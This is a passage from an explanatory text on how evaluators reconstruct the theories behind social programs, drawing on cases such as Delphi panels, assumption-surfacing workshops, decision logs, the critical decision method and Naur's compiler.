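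Christie and Alkin therefore started with what people did. They interviewed all 32 field staff in four groups. Those who worked directly with promising pupils named 13 activities, and those who worked on reforming schools named 24. The evaluators then mailed an anonymous questionnaire to the 19 people in the program for pupils, asking how much impact each of the 13 activities had on each of the six conditions. Fifteen replied, and no answer had a majority on 29 of the 78 pairings. After a second round, in which respondents saw one another's reasons, only two pairings remained unsettled.

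The respondents gave the top rating, "great impact", to 51 of the 78 pairings, and rated summer residential courses as having a great impact on all six conditions. Christie and Alkin acknowledged that such ratings were not the most valid measure of impact. The resulting table is also limited as a program theory, because it records which connections staff saw but not why they expected them. This makes it closer to a causal map than to a set of mechanisms.

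The most interesting result concerned "service learning", in which high school pupils visited middle schools to teach younger pupils how to study. It was a major part of the program, yet staff rated it "not applicable" to all six conditions, so Christie and Alkin made it the next subject of their evaluation. Staff may well have had a theory that the six conditions didn't cover, since the program's own description of service learning includes a mechanism, "Students learn by teaching." They may also have been running the activity without any theory. An open question, such as "What do the older pupils get out of this?", could have shown which was the case.

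### Can people report their own reasons?

All these methods assume that people can give a roughly accurate account of their thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. They argued that people usually explain their own behavior by naming whatever cause seems plausible, much as an outsider would.

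PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People* retells their best-known experiment, in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right about four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

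In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one, and asked for reasons. Many people didn't notice the swap and explained a choice they had never made. Their reasons differed very little from those people gave for their real choices. An interviewer therefore can't judge whether an explanation is accurate by how sincere or detailed it sounds.

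Philosophers still disagree about what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptics are wrong about what introspection is supposed to detect. For instance, a shopper might correctly report that the last pair felt softer without knowing that its position made it feel that way.

The force of the objection depends on what the evaluator asks. An evaluator who asks "Why should this course help people find work?" wants to know what the respondent believes about other people. A plausible causal story answers that, even if the respondent has just made it up. But an evaluator who asks "Why did you fund this course and not the other one?" wants to know what caused the respondent's own decision, and the evidence is directly relevant to that. A funder may say that the course had better results when the real reason was that its applicant was interviewed last that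 day. In Argyris and Schön's terms, the objection is much more serious for theories-in-use than for espoused theories.

### When to ask, and in what words

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that psychologists should treat what people say as data and work out how people produce it. In their model, someone thinking aloud puts into words the information currently in short-term memory. Such reports can be trustworthy, but reports become unreliable when people are asked about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer. The shoppers had presumably paid no attention to the order of the stockings, so they had no memory of its influence to report.

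Evaluators should ask people about a decision while they are making it, or soon after. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people who talked while making a decision generally revealed more about their steps than people who described it afterward. To learn how a manager selects childcare centers for a program, an evaluator could ask the manager to think aloud while reading the next few applications. If that is impractical, an interview the same day, with the applications on the table, is better than one at the end of the year.

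The evaluator's questions should stay close to what the manager had in mind. "What did you look at first?" and "What were you comparing it with?" are about things the manager probably noticed. "Why do you prefer small centers?" calls for a general explanation and assumes a preference the manager may not have. The evaluator should use "why" sparingly even while the manager is making a decision. Ericsson and Simon concluded that talking changes how people think only when they have to report things they would not otherwise have attended to. A manager who must justify each step may start choosing centers that are easy to justify.

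The evaluator can ask about mechanisms after the manager has described the decision. If the manager says, "I looked at whether the director had signed the form herself," the evaluator can ask what the manager would infer about the center from a signature. The manager might answer that a program fails when the director isn't committed to it, a belief the evaluator can then test.

These precautions help little when a program's designers made their main decisions ten years ago. Their recollections will mix what they thought then with what they have since learned. Showing them a memo or a draft budget from the time may bring back some of the original reasoning, but the evaluator should first ask what they remember, so that it can be distinguished from what they read in the document.

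## Group workshops and consensus panels

Strategic assessment, another of Leeuw's three approaches, draws its evidence mainly from debate between opposed groups. The groups identify the assumptions behind their own preferred plans, then challenge one another's assumptions. In a private interview, by contrast, a manager never has to defend an explanation of the program to a colleague who disagrees.

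The method comes from business planning. Richard Mason set out its central idea in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning* (1969), after trying it on a planning problem at RMK Abrasives, and later developed it with Ian Mitroff and James Emshoff. Mason thought that a good planning technique should expose the assumptions under a plan and also suggest "new and more relevant" ones. Managers benefit from both, but an evaluator who wants to know what a program's makers believed needs only the old assumptions and has to keep the new ones separate.

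### The four stages

In the first stage, group formation, the organizer invites a wide range of people with an interest in the question and divides them so that members of each group think alike but the groups differ as much as possible. The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, a summary from the University of Cambridge, recommends groups of six to eight people who get on well. Manzano (2022) notes in *Conducting focus groups in realist evaluation* that people with similar experience may find it easier to talk and trade ideas, whereas a mixed group can reveal a lack of consensus. This is a practical reason for strategic assessment to start with like-minded groups before bringing together a mixed one.

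In the second stage, assumption surfacing, the groups meet separately. According to the European Commission's guide, each group lists the people on whom its plan depends by asking who is affected by the plan, who has an interest in it, who can influence whether it goes ahead, and who cares about it. For each stakeholder, the group writes down what it must assume about them to expect the plan to succeed. It then rates each assumption by importance and certainty.

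The third stage is a debate in which each group makes the best case for its plan and names its key assumptions, while the others may ask only clarifying questions. Everyone then discusses which assumptions differ between the groups, which ones the groups rated differently, and which of the other groups' assumptions they find most troubling.

In the fourth stage, synthesis, the groups negotiate and modify their assumptions until they agree on a set that supports a new plan. If they can't agree, they record the points in dispute and discuss what research might settle them. A failed synthesis may be more useful for a reconstruction, because it gives the evaluator two clearly stated theories and a way to test one against the other.

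### Rating assumptions by importance and certainty

Suppose a town is deciding what kind of school breakfast club to pay for. One group wants a cooked breakfast because it believes hunger keeps children from learning. Another wants early football with a slice of toast because it believes the real problem is lateness. The first group might chart its assumptions as follows, using the layout described in *Assumptional Analysis* (Storesund and Mitroff, 2024), in which importance increases from left to right and the most certain assumptions are at the top.

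| | Less important | More important |
|---|---|---|
| More certain | Most children like porridge. | The school can open its kitchen by eight. |
| Less certain | A local bakery will donate bread. | Children who go hungry at home will come early enough to eat. |

The Institute for Manufacturing suggests judging an assumption's importance by imagining that the opposite is true. If the bakery refuses, the school can buy bread, so the group can drop that assumption. But if the hungry children stay in bed, the cooked breakfast feeds only those who didn't need it, so the assumption that hungry children will come is important.

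The football group would probably put a very similar assumption in the same corner of its chart, since early football can't reduce lateness unless the late children turn up. The two groups came with opposite theories, but both plans depend on getting children out of the house earlier. The groups may not notice this until they see each other's charts. The town could then test the assumption cheaply by running the club for a few weeks and checking which children come.

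Published accounts define "certain" differently. In the European Commission's guide, the group judges how certain it is that an assumption is justified. In Kilmann's *Assumptional Analysis*, the group judges how certain it is that the assumption is either true or false, on a scale from complete certainty down to a 50/50 guess. Kilmann's chart therefore places an assumption that everyone knows to be false beside one that everyone knows to be true. He says the biggest surprise in a workshop can be discovering that a central assumption is plainly false, so a group using his version should also mark whether it considers each assumption true or false.

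Both versions of the chart record people's confidence in their assumptions, which can be misplaced. If the Dutch officials who raised municipal salaries had charted their assumptions, they would probably have rated the belief that larger towns were poaching staff as important and certain. The Institute for Manufacturing calls such assumptions "bedrock" and reserves research mainly for those that are important but uncertain. The officials might therefore have seen no need to count where the leavers went.

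One safeguard against this is to use research reviews when rating assumptions, which the European Commission's guide says groups usually do. Another is to have opponents in the room, and the method depends on their presence. Personnel officers from the larger towns, for example, could have said how many of their recruits had come from small towns.

### What would have to be true

Kilmann, who co-wrote an early paper on the method with Mitroff and Emshoff, defines assumptions as everything people must take for granted to argue convincingly for their conclusion. A group writes each assumption in the form that best supports its conclusion, even if it looks ridiculous, and only later considers whether it is true. Like warrants, these assumptions are what an argument needs, and they may include some that nobody believed.

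One of Kilmann's workshops illustrates the difference. He gathered 20 professionals in organizational change for nine hours and divided them into three groups by specialty. The human resources group dealt with matching people to jobs, the organizational development group with culture and trust, and the organizational design group with the structure of departments. Each group had to argue that its own specialty was the best way for organizations to improve. Their lists of stakeholders overlapped by about 95 percent, but the groups were surprised at how much their assumptions differed.

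Two people from each group then formed a synthesis group, which concluded that experts in each specialty assumed that experts in the other two had already done their work. Human resources experts, for instance, assumed that an organization's jobs were already well designed and that its staff trusted one another enough to give accurate information. The synthesis group recommended using all three specialties together.

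The consultants had probably concentrated on their own part of the problem and given the rest little thought. They were experienced, and are unlikely to have believed that all their clients had healthy cultures and sensible structures. The synthesis group had found a real weakness in their arguments, and the consultants could use that finding. But an evaluator who reported that human resources experts believe their clients' cultures are sound would be crediting them with a belief they would probably have denied if asked.

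Kilmann admits that he has no conventional scientific evidence for his view that the workshop changed how participants thought. Research on the method is mixed. The management scholar Richard Cosier found that several field studies supported debate between opposed plans, but that other studies favored a devil's advocate, who attacks a plan without having to propose another. A devil's advocate is also easier to arrange in a small program, where there may be no rival plan and nobody to argue for one.

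In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both techniques with ordinary consensus-seeking in a laboratory experiment. Both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and debate between opposed plans produced the best assumptions. However, members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily. A group that is satisfied at the end of a workshop may therefore not have examined its assumptions closely. The experiment measured the quality of the assumptions, but a workshop can produce excellent assumptions that nobody held beforehand.

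### The obesity workshop

Siebert and Myles (2019), in *Eliciting and reconstructing programme theory*, turned to strategic assessment after a more conventional reconstruction had failed. A public health team in a UK regional health office had commissioned them to evaluate an anti-obesity initiative while the team was still introducing it. The team was asking businesses, public bodies and voluntary organizations to pledge to make changes that would reduce obesity and get people more active.

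Siebert and Myles interviewed the team, read its marketing strategy and briefing papers, and summarized the program theory in a logframe, a table that connects a program's aims, objectives and activities. When they presented the logframe, the team told them they had got the theory wrong.

They concluded that they had been wrong to assume that team members agreed with one another and to use their own expertise to decide what the program's logic ought to be. They had used the same sources as the policy-scientific approach, and only the participant check revealed the problem. The logframe may still have been partly right despite the rejection, because if the team held several theories, any single version would have misrepresented somebody.

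Siebert and Myles proposed a workshop for the whole team. The team's senior members doubted it was necessary, and some seemed to fear that the evaluators and their own colleagues would criticize what they had planned. They eventually agreed to half a day, but some of them became openly hostile during the workshop. Siebert and Myles kept explaining that they had come to help the team discuss its theory, kept the atmosphere playful, and let participants take a larger part in running the discussion. By their account, those who had resisted most eventually joined in and listened to the others.

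The workshop had four exercises:

1. Each person listed the program's goals, outcomes and expectations, ranked them by importance, and read the list to the group.
2. Pairs placed the program's activities on a diagram of concentric circles, with those they controlled in the center and those they could barely influence at the edge.
3. Participants sorted the activities into four types: persuading people to live more healthily, legislating, counseling individuals, and developing communities. This scheme, by the health researcher Alan Beattie, separates actions imposed by authority from negotiated ones, and actions aimed at individuals from those aimed at groups.
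4. Participants corrected a partly completed concept map and drew the links between its elements.

Participants found the second exercise "almost cathartic", because it let them talk openly about how little of the program they controlled and what they could realistically count as success. They struggled most with the third, where their different theories began to show. If one person thinks an activity is meant to persuade individuals and another thinks it is meant to develop a community, they expect it to work through different mechanisms, even if they have described it in the same words for months. These differences could easily have gone unnoticed in a general discussion of the program's aims.

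Siebert and Myles matched the exercises to the four stages of strategic assessment, but the resemblance is loose. They didn't divide the participants into opposed groups or ask them to rate assumptions by importance and certainty. Only the public health team took part, so the organizations that were supposed to make and keep the promises couldn't say whether the team's assumptions about them were right. In Mason and Mitroff's version, the participants would have listed those organizations as stakeholders and written down what they assumed about each one.

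The evaluators also supplied much of the content of the final map. Before the workshop, they had entered the goal of reducing obesity and the actions needed to reach it, which they took from a 2007 government report, *Tackling Obesities*. They had also added the steering group, its activities and some possible pitfalls as unconnected items. The participants supplied the links and could change anything the evaluators had entered, but it is easier to accept an item on a printed map than to notice that one is missing.

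By the end of the workshop, the team had agreed on a theory that Siebert and Myles thought reflected its shared understanding better than the logframe had. The evidence is their own account of the workshop, which they designed and ran. They don't compare the finished map with the lists people wrote at the start, so readers can't tell how much the team agreed before that day. It probably didn't agree on much, because it had conceived the program as a loose network of partners and nobody had tried to work out how the partners' activities would reduce obesity.

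### The Studio Schools panel

In the obesity workshop, senior staff sat in the same room as the people they managed. A Delphi panel avoids this by collecting opinions through repeated anonymous questionnaires. After each round, the organizers summarize the answers for the panel, so members can reconsider their views without knowing who said what.

In *Involving stakeholders in programme theory specification* (2016), Van Urk, Grant and Bonell used a Delphi panel to reconstruct the theory behind Studio Schools. These were a new type of state secondary school in England, first opened in 2010, that combined ordinary examinations with business projects, personal coaching and work placements for pupils aged 14 to 19. The panel worked only in writing, between December 2012 and August 2013. Of its ten members, three had helped to devise the schools, three worked for the Studio Schools Trust, which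 promoted the schools, and four were principals.

In the first round, the panelists received a logic model that was blank except for one example under each of six headings (objectives, inputs, activities, outputs, short-term outcomes and long-term outcomes). They were not given a draft theory. Under each heading, they could name up to eight components, with a short explanation of what each one meant and why it mattered. Nine people replied and nominated 314 items. Van Urk and Grant separately merged these into a list without duplicates, then settled their differences by discussion, which left 59 items. They sent this list to the panelists with a note showing each person what had happened to their suggestions, and nobody objected.

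In the second round, all ten panelists rated how relevant each item was to the Studio Schools model on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers ignored the highest and lowest rating for each item. They accepted the item if all the remaining ratings were 8 or above and rejected it if all were 4 or below.

| Type of component | Rated | Accepted | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | 7 | 3 | 4 |
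| Inputs | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Activities | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Outputs | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Short-term outcomes | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Long-term outcomes | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 59 | 32 | 27 |

The panel rejected none of the items, which is not very surprising, since its own members had suggested them. Panelists agreed most about what the schools needed and what pupils should gain in the short term, and much less about what the schools should do in between. Some gave low ratings because an item applied only to certain schools or wasn't unique to the model, so the uncertain activities don't necessarily reflect a dispute about causes.

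The rule for ignoring extreme ratings kept one eccentric answer from blocking an item, but it also let the panel accept an item that one member had rated 1. Because the panel included only three of the schools' originators, the rule could discard a third of their ratings on an item. An evaluator who wants the originators' theory should look at their ratings separately before applying such a rule.

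There was no third round. The first author, van Urk, decided on the 27 uncertain items by looking for explicit support in the panelists' comments, the Trust's documents, and interviews he had already held with five of the originators and Trust staff. He admitted 15 items and left out 12. He included "Personalised curriculum", which had a median rating of 10 but had been given a 7 by at least two people, because a Trust document described it as one of seven essential elements. He left out "Portfolio", which had a median of 8.5, because no source supported it. He followed a clear rule, but 15 of the 47 components entered the model without meeting the panel's own standard of consensus.

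### Components without links

The panel had rated components, but a program theory also needs causal links between them. Van Urk added these links afterward from the same comments, interviews and documents, without using the ratings, which were the most systematic part of the study.

Hoogerwerf warned about this kind of gap in 1984. He considered survey questions inadequate for reconstructing a policy theory if they show how people see the features of things but not how they think those things are related, because he thought a set of assumptions needs beliefs about relations to be a theory. The Studio Schools panel, for example, gave work experience a median rating of 9, which shows that the panelists thought it belonged in the model. But those who gave it a 9 may have had different effects in mind. Some may have expected a placement to teach pupils to be punctual, and others may have expected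 it to introduce them to an employer who might hire them later.

Van Urk required explicit support for each link in the model, and many of the panelists' comments explained how an item fitted into the model as a whole. All ten panelists received the draft with an invitation to suggest changes. Four asked him to separate some components that he had combined under common themes. He did so, and nobody raised any concerns about the final version.

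But a link might rest on one founder's remark or a sentence in a Trust document, and the later approval doesn't show how many people already believed it. Van Urk and colleagues call this approval "passive" and acknowledge that another round of rating might have led to a different set of components. It might also have changed the links. A busy principal may check that the school's main activities are on the diagram without checking the arrows.

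The researchers could have used a third questionnaire to ask about the links directly. The five activities and eight short-term outcomes that the panel had accepted outright make only 40 pairs, about half as many as Christie and Alkin asked outreach staff at UCLA to rate. For each pair, panelists could have said whether the activity leads to the outcome and, unlike the UCLA staff, explained why. This would have lengthened the study, since the second round alone took nine weeks because the researchers waited for everyone to reply.

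Participants in the obesity workshop drew the links between components, many of which the evaluators had supplied, whereas in the Studio Schools study a researcher linked components that the participants had supplied. An evaluator could combine the strengths of both studies by collecting components through an anonymous questionnaire and then asking the same people to connect them.

### Recovering a theory or creating one

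Even if all the content comes from participants, a workshop may give them a shared theory that they didn't have before. Van Urk and colleagues say their approach aims to make "consensual and explicit what might be contested and implicit". Making a theory explicit is reconstruction, but building consensus also changes the theory unless everyone already agreed.

Group members can agree for reasons unrelated to what they believe. Junior staff may defer to a director, or people may agree just to end the meeting. In *Break the Vicious Cycle of Groupthink Using Assumptional Analysis*, Kilmann describes how groups can substitute agreement for reality, reasoning that if they all agree, they must be right. He recommends assumptional analysis as a remedy because it forces groups to state and defend their assumptions. The debate may well do this, but the method then asks members to agree again when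 they synthesize their views.

Manzano advises realist evaluators to look for contradictions and disagreement in a group rather than consensus. Her example is a program in Nigeria that paid women to use health services during and after pregnancy. An evaluator suggested to a group of women that the money made them more confident about going to a health center. They disagreed and said the baby's safety mattered most. When the evaluator asked eight women why they used a particular center, five gave different reasons, including its cost, the chance to pay later, the attitude of the staff and a shared religion. They also said other women stayed away because there wasn't always a doctor.

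A workshop that had to agree on one theory might have reduced all this to "women want good, affordable care". That would have been true, but it would have hidden that a cash payment could attract a woman short of money and do nothing for one who feared a difficult birth. These women were participants, but designers' theories can also lose such distinctions when a group looks for wording everyone can accept.

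Still, a newly created theory can be more useful than an accurate record of the old ones. The obesity team was still introducing its initiative. If its members disagreed about what the partners' promises were for, an accurate record would have shown the disagreement, but they would still have had to decide what to ask of the next partner. The workshop gave them a common basis for that decision and for choosing measures of success. People who help write a theory may also be more willing to let an evaluator test it. Van Urk and colleagues hoped for this kind of support because they needed a model to guide a later evaluation of the schools.

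This defense works for future decisions, but it doesn't help an evaluator who has to explain why a program took the form it did or judge whether its makers had good reasons at the time. Studio Schools opened in 2010, and the panel finished its work in 2013. Its model may describe fairly well what ten people thought the schools were for by then, but it can't establish what the founders had in mind when they decided to send pupils on work placements. An evaluator who used the later model to judge that decision might credit the founders with reasoning that a principal had contributed, or blame them for ignoring a link that nobody had yet thought of.

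The simplest way to keep the two apart is to record each person's theory before the group meets. Siebert and Myles came close to this in their first exercise, but they asked for goals, outcomes and expectations. They could have added one more question: "How will the program bring that about?" People should answer in writing and alone, and the evaluator should keep the answers unchanged. After the workshop, the evaluator can compare the agreed theory with them link by link. For a breakfast club with a staff of five, the result might look like this:

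| Link in the agreed theory | Who wrote it beforehand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Children who have eaten concentrate better. | Four of the five | Recovered |
| The club gets children to school on time, so they miss less of the first lesson. | The cook wrote the first half and a teacher the second | Assembled from two people's beliefs |
| Parents who meet staff at the door help more with homework. | Nobody | New, or never stated before |

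The last label has to remain provisional, because a person who writes a theory in ten minutes will leave things out, and a colleague's remark may remind them of what they omitted. The evaluator can ask those who supported the link whether they remember acting on it. If the head teacher says she moved the club from the hall to the front entrance two years ago so that staff would see the parents, the group has probably recalled an old belief. If nobody can think of an example, the evaluator should treat the link as new.

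A useful follow-up is to ask everyone to write down the theory again a month or two after the workshop, without looking at the agreed version. If their accounts now match, the workshop has created a shared theory that staff can at least state. If they have gone back to their original answers, they do not hold the agreed theory, and the evaluator should plan to test several theories instead of one.

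## Inferring beliefs from decisions and daily work

A head teacher who moves a breakfast club to the school's front entrance so that staff will meet parents is acting on a belief about parents, even if she has never put it into words. Decisions like hers are the most direct evidence of a theory-in-use, the theory that guides what people do. They are also ambiguous, because an evaluator who sees only the move can't tell whether she made it to meet parents or for a practical reason, such as a leaking roof in the hall.

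### Traces of a theory at work

A manager's spending is usually better evidence of what they think matters than their praise in an annual report. A manager gives up very little by praising every part of a program, but money spent on a cook can't also be spent on a football coach. Other traces of practice also involve giving something up, and each has more than one possible explanation.

| Trace | Example from a breakfast club | Belief it suggests | Another explanation |
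|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | After a cut, the school keeps the cook and drops the early football. | The club works mainly by relieving hunger. | The cook has a permanent contract. |
| Hiring | The school hires someone who knows the local families. | The club works through contact with parents. | Nobody else applied. |
| Dropped project | Staff stop phoning the parents of late children. | Lateness isn't the main problem. | The secretary who made the calls has left. |
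| Measurement | Staff record when children arrive but not what they eat. | The club is meant to reduce lateness. | The school has to keep an attendance register anyway. |
| Crisis | The kitchen floods, and staff open the hall without food. | Bringing the children together matters more than feeding them. | Parents have already left for work. |

Most of a budget repeats last year's, so an evaluator learns more from what changed than from the totals. Dropped projects are easy to overlook because annual reports tend to describe what an organization did, not what it stopped doing. Comparing two years' plans is a quick way to find them.

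What an organization measures can reveal what its staff take for granted. *Developing program theory for purveyor programs* (Oosthuizen and Louw, 2013) describes a South African agency that supported 17 local organizations in running peer education to prevent HIV among young people. After three years, the agency had no agreed theory of how its support should work. It monitored how the local organizations delivered peer education but did little to monitor its own training and advice. Its staff may have assumed that the advice worked, or donors may have asked only about the young people.

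In a crisis, people have to choose quickly, often without consulting the plan. The European Commission's guide recommends working with managers on "strategic breakdown situations" and getting involved as they deal with urgent problems. But people under pressure may do whatever is easiest, so an evaluator should check whether they made similar choices when they had more time.

### Observers and decision logs

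Observers need to know what to look for. *Evaluating an organization-wide disparity reduction program* examined efforts to reduce health disparities at Clalit, an Israeli health organization. The researchers attended a meeting between clinic teams and regional managers and noted which priorities the clinics presented, who presented them, whether the discussion was open or defensive, and what solutions the managers proposed. The managers' solutions are probably the most useful for reconstructing a theory. If managers respond to every disappointing figure by ordering more training, they seem to believe that staff lack skills, even if the program's plan names a different cause.

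Informal observation can add to this. For *A process for developing an implementation intervention*, researchers spent three days in each program. They sat in on intake interviews, group therapy and staff meetings, and watched from places such as nurses' stations to see how patients moved through the clinic and how staff dealt with one another. Three days may be enough to learn who makes decisions, but an observer is unlikely to see a budget cut or a resignation in that time. Staff may also follow the official procedure more closely while someone is watching.

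A decision log can cover the rest of the year. Whoever makes a decision writes down the same day what they chose, what they rejected, what they expected to happen and who disagreed. The rejected options matter because a choice is evidence of a belief only if the person could have chosen something else. Sometimes a researcher keeps the log instead. In the 2025 evaluation plan *Exploring peer education for migrant informal caregivers of mentally ill loved ones*, a researcher records meetings and key decisions and will later compare the notes with the program theory.

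Practitioners can also keep diaries. Riley and Hawe (2009), in *A typology of practice narratives*, studied an Australian program to prevent depression among new mothers. Nine community development officers, who had common training, ran the same specified components in eight communities. The officers kept diaries for two years, averaging about 40,000 words each, and the researchers didn't show the diaries to the officers' managers.

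Riley and Hawe identified five patterns of practice. In the "romantic" pattern, change came through personal relationships. An officer who worked this way worried she was behind with the program's information directory because she had spent her time getting to know people. When the research team clarified what the directory required, she was glad she hadn't rushed ahead and made promises she couldn't keep. In the "technologist" pattern, change came from the program's components, so meeting deadlines and following instructions mattered most. An evaluator who read only the program's specifications would have missed this difference.

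The diaries show how officers understood events, and Riley and Hawe didn't set out to check whether everything happened as described. The officers wrote least when the program took up all their time, so a log is likely to have gaps during a crisis, when decisions may reveal the most about people's beliefs.

### The critical decision method

An interview soon after the crisis can fill some of those gaps. The American psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s, while studying how fire commanders make decisions under pressure. The interview concerns one real incident, preferably a difficult one in which the person's experience made a difference. The interviewer goes over it several times:

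1. The person tells the story from beginning to end, with few interruptions.
2. The two of them build a timeline and mark each point where the person made a decision or came to see the situation differently.
3. For each of these points, the interviewer asks what the person noticed, what they expected to happen next, what they wanted to achieve and what else they could have done.
4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a beginner would have done or what the person would have done if one detail had been different.

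Experienced commanders seldom compared options. They usually recognized the kind of fire and knew what to do, and one said he couldn't remember ever making a decision. Asking him for his theory of firefighting would probably have been useless, but commanders could describe what they had seen at a particular fire and what they had expected it to do. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter later used the method with nurses in newborn intensive care, who described signs of infection that were missing from the training literature of the time.

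For a breakfast club, the incident might be the morning the kitchen flooded. The interviewer could ask the head teacher what she thought the children would do if she kept the hall shut. If she answered, "They'd have gone to the park and missed the first lesson," she would be expressing a causal belief about lateness, not hunger. The interviewer could then ask what she would have done if the hall had flooded but the kitchen had been fine.

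The method relies on memory, and the head teacher may have worked out her reasons afterward. Questions about what she saw and expected are safer than questions about why she acted, for the reasons Ericsson and Simon gave. The interviewer can also check the timeline against messages she sent that morning. How she acted during one flood may still be a poor guide to how she runs the club on an ordinary day.

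### A gym scheme in London

Downey, Shearn and colleagues (2021), in *Behaviour change practices in exercise referral schemes*, used long observation to build a program theory of what makes staff use behavior change techniques. In such schemes, doctors and other health professionals refer inactive patients with chronic illnesses to an exercise specialist. The researchers studied a scheme in a London borough that offered 12 weeks at a gym. British guidance recommended that staff use the techniques to help patients become more active, but didn't explain how a service could get its staff to use them.

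They began with 13 documents, including national guidance and local service specifications. These documents and Downey's first impressions gave them four broad areas of theory, with more than 70 possible activities and 30 possible mechanisms. Over eight months, Downey spent 245 hours at the scheme, sometimes taking part in the work and sometimes only watching. In his notes, he kept asking what made the things he saw possible. In the last month, he interviewed all eight frontline staff and discussed the draft theories with them.

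The researchers eventually merged two of the four areas, dropped another and added a new one. Their final theory is that staff are more likely to use the techniques if the service plans and trains for them, if leaders support them, and if staff have regular contact with the doctors who refer patients. A theory based only on the documents would have been noticeably different.

It is harder to tell how much of the change came from observation, because the article quotes only the formal interviews. Readers can't see what Downey observed or which event led him to drop an area. Van Urk and colleagues complain that evaluators rarely report exactly how their evidence led to the finished theory. The article's theory is about what makes staff use the techniques, not why the techniques should make patients exercise, so Weiss would have called it an implementation theory.

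The interviews contain some evidence about beliefs of the second kind. One staff member had taken courses unrelated to the job, in counseling skills and mental health first aid, and complained that the service looked only at targets. Taking these courses suggests the staff member believed that patients change more readily when someone listens to them. Whoever set the targets may have believed something else, or may only have needed to report numbers to the council.

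Frontline staff may act on theories that a program's designers never held. *The implementation realities of a digital antenatal care improvement intervention*, a 2026 study of health facilities in Nepal, found that health workers provided care according to their own logic, circumstances and values. Some of their departures from the program's design were good for pregnant women and others were bad. Watching them would help an evaluator reconstruct the workers' theory of good care, but not the designers' reasons for introducing a digital tool.

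### Naur's compiler

The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that some knowledge of this kind can't be passed on in writing. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes two teams that worked on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Group A had built the compiler, and group B wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger programming language and a different computer. Group B had the complete program text with notes, much written discussion of the design, and a promise of personal advice from group A.

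Group B worked out how to add the new features and sent its plans to group A for review. In several major cases, the plans made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation covered at length. Instead, group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

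Naur's other example was a system for monitoring industrial production, with about 200,000 lines of code in each installation. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on the annotated code and what they already knew, and couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at individual installations had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the fault-finding programmers could easily clear up.

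Naur concluded that a programmer's main product is a theory, and that the code and documents are secondary. He used the word as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle did, to mean the knowledge a person needs to do something intelligently and to explain, justify and answer questions about it. Such knowledge is broader than a set of causal beliefs. Naur argued that it can't be fully written down, because it includes recognizing when a new demand resembles something the program already does, and no set of rules can define that resemblance. He therefore thought it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and warned that people who tried might end up with a different theory.

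Naur's compiler case is good evidence that people can hold a working theory that capable, motivated readers fail to get from a full set of documents, but it doesn't show that nobody could have written a better set. The documentation discussed the facilities that group B overlooked, so group B had trouble seeing when they applied. Group A could put its knowledge into words once it had a specific plan to criticize. Naur drew on his own experience and that of people he had spoken to, and he didn't look for teams that had managed well with documents alone.

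Group A's reaction suggests that evaluators could propose a change to the program and see who objects. Suppose an evaluator suggests handing out breakfast at the classroom door. The cook may not object, while a teacher protests that she would no longer have time to notice which children were upset. She might never have mentioned this if the evaluator had asked her why the club works.

Naur called a computer program dead once the team that understood it had broken up, even if people still used it. A social program can also carry on after its founders leave. Its staff may continue an activity because they inherited it, so an evaluator who infers a belief from the activity may be describing what people who left years ago believed.

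### Six hundred Finnish permits

Evaluators can also start from a reconstructed theory and check whether practice fits it. Kautto and Similä (2005) did this in *Recently Introduced Policy Instruments and Intervention Theories* with a change in Finnish environmental law. Finland had replaced five permits with a single environmental permit to carry out a European directive. The old permits covered air pollution, water pollution, waste, health and relations with neighbors. Any effect on the environment would take years to appear, but officials and the public wanted an early evaluation.

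Kautto and Similä reconstructed the theory behind the reform and used it to identify what would have to happen before the environment could benefit. According to that theory, the new permits needed certain characteristics. The authorities had granted more than 600 permits in the first two years, so Kautto and Similä could check, and they found that the permits had not changed as the theory assumed. They added that the permits might still change, possibly because the evaluation itself would lead the authorities to pay more attention to the gaps.

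This is strong evidence about outputs. If the reform was supposed to protect the environment by changing the permits, and the permits hadn't changed in the necessary ways, the reform couldn't yet be working through them.

The finding is much weaker evidence about beliefs, because different beliefs and circumstances could have produced the same 600 permits. The legislators may have expected the permits to change. The officials who wrote them may have disagreed with the reform, or agreed with it but lacked the time or expertise to write different permits. They may also have reused familiar wording out of habit, or thought that the law didn't allow them to demand more.

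The mismatch also does not show that Kautto and Similä reconstructed the theory wrongly. In *Effectiveness Evaluation of Environmental Policy*, Mickwitz explains that an intervention theory describes how people intend a policy to work, and evaluators then check how closely reality matches it. He adds that official justifications are often general enough to support several theories, so permits that do not fit one theory may fit another.

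The reform rested largely on the assumption that its main targets were large factories, but Mickwitz reports in *Lectio praecursoria*, a 2006 lecture, that farms received more permits than any other category in the first two years. The number of farms that needed permits is not evidence of what officials believed about farms. The assumption could also be right in one sense, since a few large factories may pollute more than many farms.

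To learn what the officials believed, an evaluator would have to find points where they had a real choice. The evaluator could compare the permits that different officials wrote for similar factories, or read the drafts. If an official had added a condition to stop a factory from reducing its air pollution by discharging more waste into a river, and a superior had removed the condition, the official probably shared the reform's theory, even though the final permit didn't show it. The evaluator could also use the critical decision method to go through a recent permit with the person who wrote it.

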